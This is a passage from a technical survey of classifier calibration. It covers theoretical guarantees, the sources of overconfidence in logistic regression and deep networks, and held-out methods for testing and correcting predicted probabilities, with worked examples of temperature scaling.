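
Their last suggestion is that stochastic gradient descent may easily find the update that makes a deep network compute κ(f(x)) instead of f(x). If so, training would already have made any such update that lowered the loss. They call this informal and speculative. Nakkiran and colleagues rely on a similar assumption for language models, and cite a 2024 theorem as partial support. Roughly, if small networks can compute a set of adjustments, then minimising the loss over slightly larger networks leaves little to gain from those adjustments. But that theorem, too, assumes that training finds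 the minimum.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A classifier is calibrated exactly when no function of its output lowers a strictly proper loss | Proved |
| A small gap means a small smooth calibration error, and the reverse | Proved |
| Minimising loss plus a mild complexity penalty gives a small gap | Proved for the population loss, if the class is closed under post-processing |
| Adding layers until the loss stops falling gives a small gap | Proved for the population loss, if every run reaches its minimum |
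| Ordinary gradient descent on a deep network gives a small gap | Conjecture |

The conjecture is plausible because it can hold even if the network is far from the global optimum, gets many cases wrong and ignores useful information in the input. It also fits the finding by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues that readjusting the outputs of large language models barely lowers their loss. But training with cross-entropy doesn't guarantee that the conjecture holds, so one still has to check it for a particular network.

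### Guarantees from a finite sample

The proofs about training all use the population loss, which no developer can compute. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, replace it by the squared error on n training examples plus λ times the squared size of the function, a standard penalty. They again assume that the class is closed under post-processing. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training sample,

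smCE(f) ≤ √(λ + t) + 6R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Here t is how far the penalised training loss is above its minimum, and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in the class can fit random noise. The first term bounds the calibration error on the training data, and the other two bound how much that error can differ on new data. A similar bound holds for cross-entropy.

Fujisawa and Futami study kernel methods to find out which models are closed under post-processing. Kernel methods predict with a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs, and the kernel is the formula for similarity. The Laplace kernel uses e^(−|x − x′|), and the Gaussian kernel squares the distance in the exponent.

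| Kernel | Input is a single number | Input has several dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Closed | Not closed |
| Gaussian | Not closed | Not closed |

Only one of the four cases satisfies the assumption. The allowed adjustments can have kinks, and the functions that a Gaussian kernel produces are too smooth to include adjustments that do. The one successful case applies to correcting the outputs of an existing binary classifier, where the input is a single number, but not to ordinary classification, where inputs have many dimensions.

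For the other three cases, Fujisawa and Futami prove a weaker bound that needs only a kernel flexible enough to approximate any continuous function. They state that the bounds shrink like n^(−1/2) with closure and n^(−1/4) without it. But these rates are for a fixed λ, which leaves a √λ term that more data can't remove. If λ shrinks with n at the best speed, the rates become n^(−1/4) and n^(−1/6). Halving the bound then takes 16 times as much data with closure and 64 times as much without it.

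The bound's constants are also large. For the Laplace kernel on a single number, even with perfect optimisation, the bound falls below 1 only at about 14,000 examples and below 0.1 at about 144 million. The errors measured in their experiments were much smaller. They used kernel methods to correct the outputs of small networks on two image datasets, and the smooth calibration error fell as the number of examples grew. On artificial data, the error was lowest at a moderate λ and rose on either side. With kernel logistic regression, an extremely large λ brought the error back towards zero, because the predictions collapsed to the base rate, which is calibrated but uninformative.

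Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, don't assume closure. They first bound the difference between the smooth calibration error on the training sample and on the population, for all functions in a class at once. They then bound the smooth calibration error on the training sample using the derivative of the loss with respect to each example's logit. This derivative is f(x) − y, so this calibration error is small if no allowed function of the logit correlates with the derivative.

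For gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees fitted one after another, Futami and Nitanda show that the smallest training error over T rounds is at most of order 1/T. Their proof requires the depth of the trees to be at least the number of features. With 30 features, each tree can therefore have about a billion leaves. The bound for new data is useful only when the sample is much larger than the number of leaves, so the guarantee has the same shortage of data as a table with a row for every input. They acknowledge that shallow trees are often well calibrated in practice, which their theorem doesn't explain.

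Their results for kernel boosting and two-layer networks don't need deep trees, but they assume that some function separates the two labels in the training data by a clear margin. Under this assumption, the average of |f(x) − y| on the training data goes to zero as training continues. The training predictions are then calibrated only because they are all nearly 0 or 1 and nearly all correct. A network can also bring this average close to zero on noisy labels by memorising the training sample. The theorems rule this out by limiting the model's complexity relative to the number of examples. For kernel boosting, reducing the error tenfold requires about 10,000 times as many examples.

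## From training data to new data: where overconfidence comes from

A classifier can satisfy the weaker condition on its training data and violate it on new data. No adjustment of its outputs would then lower the training loss, but some adjustment would lower the loss on new data.

A short calculation for two labels shows why the error on new data usually takes the form of overconfidence. Write each training label as y = p(x) + ε, where ε is its chance deviation from the true probability. At a stationary point of the training loss, the errors y − f(x) average to zero over the training data when weighted by the logit z(x), so

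average of (f(x) − p(x)) · z(x) = average of ε · z(x)

The left side is positive when the predictions are on the whole more extreme than the true probabilities. The right side would average zero over fresh labels drawn after training. But the model was trained on these labels. When a label comes out as 1 by chance, training raises that example's logit, so ε and z are positively correlated and the classifier is overconfident.

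The right side is also the increase in loss on fresh labels. The loss on a case is ln(1 + e^z) − yz, so replacing a training label with a fresh one raises the expected loss by ε · z. The more a classifier's loss rises from the training labels to fresh ones, the more overconfident it is. For logistic regression with d weights and n examples, the rise is about d/n if the model is correct and n is much larger than d. (Akaike's information criterion, a classical method for comparing models, relies on the same count.)

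### Logistic regression with the correct model

Bai and colleagues worked out this case precisely. Each input has d independent features with a standard normal distribution, and label 1 has probability σ(w* · x), where w* is the vector of true weights. Logistic regression without a penalty fits weights ŵ to n examples. The model can express P(y | x), and there are many more examples than weights, so neither a wrong model nor memorisation can cause any miscalibration.

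They measure the calibration error at each level p:

Δ(p) = p − P(y = 1 | f(x) = p)

For p above 0.5, a positive Δ(p) means overconfidence. All inputs with prediction p have the same fitted logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), but their true logits differ. Because the features are normal, the true logits are also normally distributed among these inputs, which gives an exact formula:

Δ(p) = p − E[σ((|w\*|/|ŵ|) · cos θ · ln(p/(1 − p)) + |w\*| · sin θ · Z)]

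Here |w*| and |ŵ| are the lengths of the two weight vectors, θ is the angle between them, and Z is a standard normal variable.

Suppose the true weights have length 1, the fitted weights have length 1.16, and the angle between them is 25 degrees. These are roughly the values that the first-order formulas of Bai and colleagues give when d/n = 0.05. If the direction were right, a prediction of 0.9 would correspond to a frequency of 0.87, because the fitted weights are too long. The wrong direction lowers the frequency further, to 0.84, for two reasons. Part of the fitted logit comes from combinations of features that are unrelated to the label. The true logit also varies among inputs with the same prediction, and this variation pulls the average probability towards 0.5.

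The table shows the two reliability diagrams for this example, ignoring sampling noise. To first order, the frequencies on the training data differ from the predictions by at most about 0.002.

| Prediction | Frequency on training data | Frequency on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

In a reliability diagram, the points for the training data lie on the diagonal. The points for new data lie below it for predictions over 0.5 and, by symmetry, above it for predictions under 0.5. A developer who checked calibration only on the training data would miss this overconfidence.

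The theorem covers the limit in which n and d grow together at a fixed ratio. If d/n is small enough, Δ(p) converges to a positive number roughly proportional to d/n for every p between 0.5 and 1. Ten times as many examples therefore make the overconfidence about ten times smaller. The bound that Liu and colleagues proved shrinks only as √(d/n). In the example above, the ECE is about 0.04, while that bound would allow 0.11.

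Textbook theory, which keeps d fixed while n grows, predicts random errors of order 1/√n rather than this bias. Those errors are about as likely to make the classifier underconfident as overconfident. The bias is of order d/n, so it is larger than these errors only when d exceeds roughly √n, which is about 45 features for 2,000 examples.

Bai and colleagues simulated logistic regression with n = 2,000 and d = 100 and found it overconfident at all confidence levels. In further simulations, they kept d at 100 and varied d/n from 0.01 to 0.25. The overconfidence grew with d/n, and the average curves were almost identical to the theoretical ones, even though the theory is for infinite n and d.

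They also tested the result on photographs, whose features aren't normally distributed. They fitted a multiclass logistic regression to 25,000 images from five classes of CIFAR-10, drew artificial labels from the fitted model, and fitted a second regression to those labels, so that its model was correct by construction. Both regressions were overconfident, the second more than the first.

Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, used the formula to correct the classifier's predictions. They showed how to estimate the angle θ from the data when n and d are of similar size and the covariance of the features is known. Their predictor averages the sigmoid over artificial noise, using more noise when the angle is larger, and is calibrated in the limit. If the fitted weights were perpendicular to the true ones, it would predict the base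 rate for every input.

Overconfidence isn't a mathematical necessity, however. Bai and colleagues show that its sign depends on the curvature of the function that turns logits into probabilities. The sigmoid is concave for positive logits, so variation in the true logit lowers the average probability. A convex function would raise it. They constructed an example that is convex for logits between 0 and π:

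σ(z) = 1/2 + (z − sin z)/(4π) for z between −2π and 2π

If this function generates the labels and the model uses it with a matching loss, the fitted classifier is underconfident for some predictions. In their simulation, this happened only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. No such function can cause underconfidence at every confidence level, because an increasing function that never exceeds 1 can't be convex for all positive logits.

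### Image classifiers since 2017

Interest in the calibration of neural networks grew after Guo and colleagues measured it in 2017. Bai and colleagues report that one of those networks, a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), had a mean confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. The difference matches the ECE of 15.0% that Guo and colleagues report. The table compares this network with others that Guo and colleagues tested on the same data, including LeNet, a small design from 1998. The last column gives the test loss after dividing the logits by one number fitted on held-out data.

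| Network | Test error | ECE | Test loss (nats) | Loss after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 4.9% | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 26.5% | 10.4% | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 28.0% | 15.0% | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.50 | 1.04 |

The 110-layer ResNet makes far fewer mistakes than LeNet, but its test loss is only a little lower. Rescaling its logits lowers that loss by 0.45 nats, so miscalibration accounts for at least that much of it, but for almost none of LeNet's loss.

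Guo and colleagues also followed a ResNet during training on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss rose. A calculation with two labels shows how this can happen. A classifier that is right 71% of the time, always with confidence 0.71, has an average loss of 0.60 nats. If its accuracy rises to 73% and its confidence to 0.95, its average loss rises to 0.85 nats, because each mistake now has a loss of 3.0 nats instead of 1.2. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that once a network classifies almost all the training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident.

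"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo et al., 2017) found that deeper and wider networks had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The paper doesn't claim that these factors cause miscalibration. Networks trained on two of its datasets had an ECE below 1%, so poor calibration wasn't universal even in 2017.

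Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, notably Vision Transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixers, two designs without the convolutions used in a ResNet. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated, but calibration differed more between families. Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture is a major cause of these differences, though they didn't isolate which aspects of it matter.

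More recent image models err in the other direction. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three on ImageNet and found all three underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older ViT had 81.8% and 0.038. The newer models' heavy pretraining and regularisation may be the cause. With two classes, for example, label smoothing gives predictions that are too close to 0.5 even at the global optimum.

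This history gives little support to a general rule that modern networks are overconfident. The direction and size of the calibration error depend on the training method and the data. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers on four medical image datasets, regardless of when the designs appeared.

### The calibration generalisation gap

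Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, proposed a simpler way to organise such results. They split the calibration error on new data into two parts:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

This inequality is true of any two numbers, so the argument depends on two empirical claims about neural networks trained with cross-entropy. First, the training ECE is close to zero throughout training, even while the network still makes many mistakes. Second, the difference between test and training ECE is at most the difference between test and training error. If both claims hold, a network that is about as accurate on new data as on its training data must be nearly calibrated on new data.

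They trained a small ViT to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 artificial images, which it saw 100 times each.

| Stage of training | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Before batch 1,000 | ECE below 0.05 | ECE below 0.05, though error is above 20% for part of this period |
| Around batch 1,000 | ECE falling | Predictions start to become overconfident |
| By batch 4,032 | ECE near 0 | ECE close to the test error |

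By the end of training, most predictions fall in the top bin of both reliability diagrams. On the training data, nearly all of those predictions are correct, so the bin lies on the diagonal. On new data, the confidence is just as high but the accuracy is lower. If training continued until every confidence reached 1, the test ECE would equal the test error, because the gap between a confidence of 1 and the accuracy is the error rate.

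The second claim also held during training for several other architectures, including ResNets, DenseNets and MLP-Mixers. But it gives only an upper limit. The Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 had a test error of 28%. Such networks make almost no errors on their training data, so the claim would allow an ECE of up to about 28%, nearly twice the actual figure.

Neither claim is a theorem. The first fails for logistic regression on the two overlapping classes, where the ECE is 0.118 even with unlimited data. Deep networks can adjust their outputs more freely than logistic regression can. Błasiok and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent makes such adjustments, and the low training ECE early in training is some evidence for this. The low ECE at the end is weaker evidence, because any network that has memorised its training data is calibrated on that data.

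*What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that if a wide range of averages for a classifier are nearly the same on training and test data, then its binned calibration errors on the two must also be similar. The assumption that these averages match is strong, and a developer would still have to find out whether it holds.

### One pass over a large corpus

Carrell and colleagues also trained the ViT on fresh images throughout, about a million in total, instead of reusing the same 10,000. Its test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 and was close to its training ECE at the end. The architecture and the number of updates were comparable, so reusing the same images likely caused the overconfidence in the first experiment.

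The calculation at the start of the section explains why. When a network sees an example for the first time, its weights can't depend on that example's label, so ε and z are uncorrelated. A network that is overconfident on new data is therefore also overconfident on the next batch, and the gradient shrinks its logits. When the examples repeat, the network has already fitted their labels, so it looks calibrated on the batch and the gradient doesn't correct its overconfidence on new data.

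A single pass isn't enough if the dataset is small, because the weights still carry noise from the labels of earlier examples, and it takes many examples to average that noise out. This is why the argument applies best to large language model pretraining, which typically uses most of its text once, and only as long as training continues in this way. *Rethinking Early Stopping* notes that fine-tuning often returns to several passes over a small dataset, and cites studies in which pretrained models lost their calibration as a result.

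Minderer and colleagues compared ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More images made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. After rescaling the logits, the ECE of one model was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 for the three datasets. Longer pretraining made calibration slightly worse. However, they fine-tuned all these models on ImageNet before measuring them, which may have hidden a benefit of the larger datasets. Pretraining on a large dataset is therefore not enough reason to expect a model to be calibrated after fine-tuning.

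### Regularisation and stopping time

Developers can also limit overconfidence by penalising large weights or stopping training early. Bai and colleagues note that this penalty generally reduces the calibration error of logistic regression, as long as it shortens the fitted weight vector without making its direction much worse. But the penalty or stopping time that gives the best direction may not give the right length.

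*Rethinking Early Stopping* analyses this conflict for two equally common classes whose features are normally distributed with different means. Two numbers describe a linear classifier in this setting. The confidence level c is the standard deviation of its logit within a class, and it grows with the length of the weights. The expertise level a depends only on the direction of the weights and determines the error rate, which is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −a/2. The classifier is calibrated when c = a. Otherwise, multiplying its logit by a/c would make its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

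A classifier with a = 2 is wrong 16% of the time. If c = 3, it is overconfident, and its predictions of 0.9 are right only 81% of the time. Multiplying its weights by 2/3 would make it calibrated without changing its error rate. Rescaling would not improve a, which determines the refinement loss (the part of the loss that post-processing can't remove).

In one example with half as many features as training examples, the penalty that minimised the total loss was a compromise between the best penalty for calibration and the best one for refinement. Choosing the penalty for refinement alone and rescaling the weights afterwards lowered the loss by 2%, and by up to 25% in other examples. Whether calibration or refinement error reaches its minimum first depends on the data. With many equally informative features, it is usually calibration error, as in the paper's image experiments. With a few informative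 features among many poor ones, it is refinement error.

The same conflict appears when a neural network trains for many passes over the data. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, calibration peaked before refinement did, and validation loss was lowest at a point that was optimal for neither. The paper therefore recommends stopping when the validation loss measured after rescaling the logits is lowest, and then rescaling the final model's logits. This usually means training longer and accepting more overconfidence until the final rescaling.

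On three image datasets, with ten runs each, this procedure gave a lower test loss than stopping at the lowest ordinary validation loss and then rescaling. It also helped on most tabular datasets with at least 10,000 rows, in a benchmark that included neural networks and boosted trees. Results on smaller datasets were noisier, partly because estimating the best scale can overfit a small validation set. A developer who uses the procedure but skips the final rescaling may get a less calibrated model than ordinary early stopping would give.

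### Calibration and the curvature of the loss

In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) looked for a connection between calibration and sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves when the weights change. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with five optimisation methods and four learning rates, and recorded both throughout training. The table gives the average correlation between ECE and sharpness.

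| Method | ECE on training data | ECE on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

On the training data, some correlation between ECE and sharpness is easy to explain. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the accuracy in each bin is 1, so the ECE is the average of 1 minus the confidence. As the confidence approaches 1, the cross-entropy becomes flatter as a function of the logits. ECE and sharpness therefore shrink together, provided the logits don't become much more sensitive to the weights. Morosini and colleagues find it more surprising that the correlation was also present before this stage.

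They explain it with the margin m, the amount by which the true label's logit exceeds the largest of the others. With K labels, they prove that

ECE ≤ (K − 1) · E[e^(−m)]

and that a similar bound holds for sharpness. On new data, this bound rarely guarantees anything. Every misclassified example has a negative margin, or zero at best, and adds at least 1 to the average. With ten labels and a test error of 20%, the bound is therefore at least 1.8, although ECE can't exceed 1.

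Low sharpness also doesn't seem to produce calibration. SAM, which favours flat regions of the loss, kept sharpness lower than ordinary gradient descent did, but its training ECE followed much the same course. Muon, which evens out the size of its steps in different directions, brought the training ECE close to zero without staying in flat regions. Its test ECE remained high because the classifier it trained had very large margins on the training examples and was then overconfident on new ones.

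Morosini and colleagues then added two penalties to the cross-entropy. One applies when a tiny change to an image alters the prediction, and the other when the margin is very sensitive to the image. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps with and without these penalties. The penalties reduced the test ECE from 0.065 to 0.019 with Muon, from 0.081 to 0.056 with stochastic gradient descent, and from 0.061 to 0.045 with AdamW. With SAM, it fell from 0.020 to 0.017, a change smaller than the variation between runs.

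Accuracy rose in all four cases, by up to 4.9 percentage points, so the penalties may have improved calibration just by reducing overfitting. This would fit the account by Carrell and colleagues, and curvature would need no special role. The experiments cover only small image classifiers, and Morosini and colleagues leave language models to future work.

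## How to test a trained classifier and correct its probabilities

A classifier is calibrated exactly when no function applied to its output lowers the population loss. We can therefore test calibration by searching for such a function using cases the classifier hasn't seen. If we find one, we can apply it to the classifier's output to correct the probabilities.

1. Collect labelled cases from the setting in which people will use the classifier. Set them aside before training and before choosing between models.
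2. Split them at random into two parts. Keep related cases, such as several records of one patient, in the same part.
3. Freeze the classifier. On the first part, fit a map κ from its output to new probabilities by minimising cross-entropy.
4. On the second part, compute the cross-entropy and the calibration error with and without κ.
5. Exchange the two parts, repeat steps 3 and 4, and average the results.
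6. If the loss fell, fit κ once more on all the held-out cases and use that version.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues test language models in this way and assign whole texts to one part or the other.

The exchange lets every case count in the score without scoring any map on the labels used to fit it. A lower loss on the cases used for fitting would not show that the classifier was miscalibrated, because most families of maps include the one that leaves predictions unchanged. The best-fitting map can therefore only match or lower the original loss on those cases, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

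### A worked example of temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T, the temperature. If a classifier with three labels computes the logits 4, 2 and 0, its probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature above 1 makes predictions less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Scaling doesn't change the order of the labels by probability, so accuracy stays the same.

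Suppose a binary classifier gives each of 400 held-out patients a logit of 2 or 4, which corresponds to a disease probability of 0.881 or 0.982. The developer splits the patients into two halves, each with 100 patients per logit. In the first half, 73 of the patients with a logit of 2 and 88 of those with a logit of 4 have the disease. In the second half, the counts are 76 and 85.

The best temperature satisfies the scale condition, so the errors sum to zero when weighted by the original logits. In the first half this gives

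2 · σ(2/T) + 4 · σ(4/T) = 2 · 0.73 + 4 · 0.88

and the solution is T = 2.01. The second half gives T = 2.11.

| | Fitted on first half, scored on second | Fitted on second half, scored on first |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Loss before (nats) | 0.613 | 0.583 |
| Loss after (nats) | 0.490 | 0.475 |
| Drop in loss (nats) | 0.122 | 0.107 |
| ECE before | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| ECE after | 0.030 | 0.010 |

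The average drop is 0.115 nats, with a standard error of about 0.03, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The remaining ECE is no cause for concern. In a group of 100 patients, the observed frequency typically differs from the true one by about 0.04, so even a calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.03 here.

### How to read a change in loss

Let c again be the frequency of label 1 among all cases with the same prediction. A map can't change the entropy H(c), so only the divergences from c differ before and after:

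L(f) − L(κ(f)) = E[KL(c, f)] − E[KL(c, κ(f))]

The first term on the right is the miscalibration part of the loss, called m earlier. The second is the miscalibration that remains after applying κ. It can't be negative, so the drop in population loss is at most m. The drop on the scoring half is an unbiased estimate of the population drop, because κ doesn't depend on the labels in that half. A drop well beyond its standard error is therefore strong evidence of miscalibration, and it estimates a lower bound on m.

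If the drop is near zero, either m is small or κ removed almost none of it. The table shows both cases, using the best temperature for four classifiers from earlier examples.

| Classifier | Miscalibration m | Left by the best temperature | Drop in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| Overconfident | 0.140 | 0 | 0.140 |
| Logistic regression on overlapping classes | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0 |

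The coarse predictor is calibrated and the logistic regression has an ECE of 0.118, but temperature scaling leaves the loss of both unchanged. A developer who tried only temperature scaling couldn't tell which one was calibrated. An increasing step function would remove all the miscalibration of the logistic regression, so a failure to reduce the loss is stronger evidence of calibration when the developer has also tried flexible maps.

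The same held-out maps can give a lower bound on the ECE. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cross-entropy with a loss that depends on the original prediction. With two labels, the estimate is the average of (y − f(x)) · s, where s is 1 if κ raises the prediction and −1 if it lowers it. Among cases with the same prediction f, this averages either c − f or f − c, so it can't exceed |c − f|. The estimate is therefore at most the ECE in expectation, and equals it when κ moves every miscalibrated prediction in the right direction, even if by the wrong amount. For the 400 patients, the estimate is 0.126, with a standard error of 0.02.

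To check such estimates, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 344 real classifiers and drew artificial labels from known probabilities, so they knew the true calibration error. With two labels, most estimators that fit and score on the same cases overestimated the error on 69% to 98% of the datasets. The held-out versions overestimated it on 13% to 34%. The default version fits a temperature and then corrects the result with boosted trees. It typically recovered 84% of the true ECE with two labels, and 72% of the equivalent measure with more than two.

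Miscalibration also can't exceed the whole loss, so for the 400 patients m lies between 0.115 and 0.598 nats, apart from sampling error. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) proposes an upper bound of this kind and reports that it stays stable as the test set shrinks, while binned errors don't. But such a bound is tight only for a classifier that is rarely wrong.

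### Maps and the data they need

John Platt introduced Platt scaling, the oldest of these maps, in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores aren't probabilities. It turns a score z into σ(az + b) by fitting a scale a and an offset b. Temperature scaling fits only the scale. With many labels, vector scaling gives each label its own scale and offset, and matrix scaling makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones.

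A map with more parameters can correct more kinds of error, but it also needs more data. When a map with k parameters is fitted to n cases, and n is much larger than k, its population loss is about k/(2n) nats above that of the best map in its family. Overfitting in logistic regression also depended on the number of parameters.

| Map | What it can correct | Parameters | Cost of estimation with 5,000 cases |
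|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Logits that are all too large or too small | 1 | 0.0001 nats |
| Platt scaling (two labels) | The same, plus a wrong base rate | 2 | 0.0002 nats |
| Vector scaling (100 labels) | A different scale and base rate for each label | 200 | 0.02 nats |
| Matrix scaling (100 labels) | Also confusions between particular labels | 10,100 | More parameters than cases |
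| Isotonic regression | Any error that preserves the order of predictions | No fixed number | Depends on the number of steps |
| Small network on the logits | Almost any function of the logits | Often tens of thousands | Depends on penalties and stopping |

Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function that is closest to the labels. Suppose label 1 occurs 70% of the time at a prediction of 0.7 but only 60% of the time at 0.8, with equally many cases of each. Isotonic regression gives both groups 0.65, because its output cannot decrease as the prediction rises. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) notes that the method's flexibility increases variance when the calibration set is small. Isotonic regression can also output a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the cross-entropy loss is then infinite if even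 one case with that output has the opposite label.

Histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin, needs even more data. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) show in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that reaching a calibration error of ε with B bins takes on the order of B/ε² cases, while scaling methods take on the order of 1/ε² if their family contains a good enough map. They propose fitting a scaling map, then averaging its outputs within each bin. These averages are more precise because the outputs vary less than the raw labels. With 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 100 bins per class, this method had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

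Temperature scaling and Platt scaling cannot express the right correction even in some simple problems. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, consider a linear classifier for two classes whose features are normally distributed within each class. The correct log-odds are the logarithm of a ratio of two normal densities, plus a constant. If the variances differ between the classes, the correct log-odds are a quadratic function of the classifier's logit, but both scaling methods can only produce linear functions of it.

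### What the experiments found

Guo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to deep networks in 2017. They were surprised that it beat vector and matrix scaling, which include it as a special case. It failed on only one dataset, a collection of Reuters news articles.

Rahimi and colleagues tested in 2020 whether extra layers trained on the logits could do better, and in their ImageNet experiments the layers did. The researchers initialised the layers to the identity, so that training started from the classifier's original logits, and used weight decay and early stopping to limit overfitting.

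They measured the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) error of the top label by sorting the test images by confidence, keeping running totals of confidence and correct predictions, and dividing the largest gap between the totals by the number of images. For a network that is overconfident at every confidence level, this is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The table gives the results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

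| Correction | KS error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| One added layer | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Two added layers | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Three added layers | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Four added layers | 1.3% | 1.8% |

Temperature scaling removed over 90% of the KS error, and the added layers brought it to between 0.5% and 1.6%. The differences among the corrected versions are hard to interpret because the error doesn't fall steadily with more layers, and accuracy measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Rahimi and colleagues also report that some narrower added layers on CIFAR-100 failed to start as the identity and reduced accuracy to chance. Accuracy is therefore worth checking after fitting any map that can reorder the labels.

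*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering nearly 2,000 model-dataset pairs. It ranks dozens of maps by how much they lower the squared error on test data. It uses squared error because this is a proper loss and, unlike ECE, penalises a map that throws information away.

With two labels, the best maps on average were Platt scaling on the logits and two close variants, one of which adds a term quadratic in the logit. With more labels, the best map was structured matrix scaling, which applies temperature scaling and then matrix scaling with penalties that depend on the numbers of labels and cases. Plain matrix scaling was barely better than temperature scaling. Binning methods scored well on binned ECE but often made the squared error worse than no correction.

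How much a correction helps depends on the classifier. Berta and colleagues found that no correction map consistently beat the uncorrected predictions on older tabular models with two labels, but on image classifiers the uncorrected predictions beat fewer than a fifth of the alternatives. They used default settings for every map and didn't include language models, so the ranking may differ with tuning or on text.

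A smaller audit, by contrast, favours isotonic regression. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested five classifiers on data about customers leaving a telephone company, with 15 random seeds. Isotonic regression was the best correction for four of the five, and temperature scaling failed on ensembles of trees trained with class weights. The paper attributes the failure to the two clusters of predictions that the weighting produced. The shift in probabilities caused by weighting may also contribute. If training counts each departing customer three times, a customer whose true probability of leaving is 0.25 gets a prediction of 0.5. The logit is then zero, so dividing it by a temperature leaves the prediction at 0.5. Platt scaling can correct this because it also adds an offset to the logit.

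These results support starting with temperature scaling for a neural network and with Platt scaling when the base rate may be wrong. A more flexible map is worth using if it lowers the held-out loss further.

### Failures and their signs

A sign of overfitting the calibration set is a loss that falls on the part used for fitting and rises on the part used for scoring. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, Berta and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that temperature scaling lowered the test loss by 0.60 nats. Matrix scaling raised it by 35 nats without penalties and lowered it by 0.61 with them. On ImageNet, vector scaling raised the loss of a DenseNet-161 by 0.007 nats without penalties and lowered it by 0.037 with them. The difference of 0.044 is close to the 0.04 that the k/(2n) rule predicts for k = 2,000 parameters and n = 25,000 images.

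A developer who tries ten maps and reports the best score on the scoring part also overfits, though less visibly, because the best map's lead is partly luck. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoid this by choosing their flexible maps on a validation set inside the fitting part, without using the scoring texts.

The choice should also rest on cross-entropy, not ECE. Horowitz and Gal (2026) warn in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* that pushing a network's predictions towards each other during training can lower ECE while accuracy and cross-entropy get worse.

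**Bias in binned ECE.** Binning can make the estimated calibration error too high or too low. Errors of opposite sign within a bin cancel, and Kumar and colleagues prove that the binned error in the population never exceeds the true error. They construct a case where the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. They also applied Platt scaling to an ImageNet classifier and measured a root-mean-square calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

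Sampling noise, by contrast, raises the binned ECE, because the observed frequency in a bin almost never equals the prediction. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time and is tested on 1,000 cases in 15 equally full bins. Each bin holds about 67 cases, so its accuracy has a standard error of 0.049, and the binned ECE is about 0.04 on average. With 100,000 cases it would be about 0.004. Using more bins reveals more hidden error but also adds noise, so an ECE that grows with the number of bins isn't by itself a sign of miscalibration.

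For the squared calibration error, one can subtract most of the noise. If a bin has nₛ cases and observed frequency ȳ, the estimator that Kumar and colleagues recommend replaces its squared gap by

(prediction − ȳ)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(nₛ − 1)

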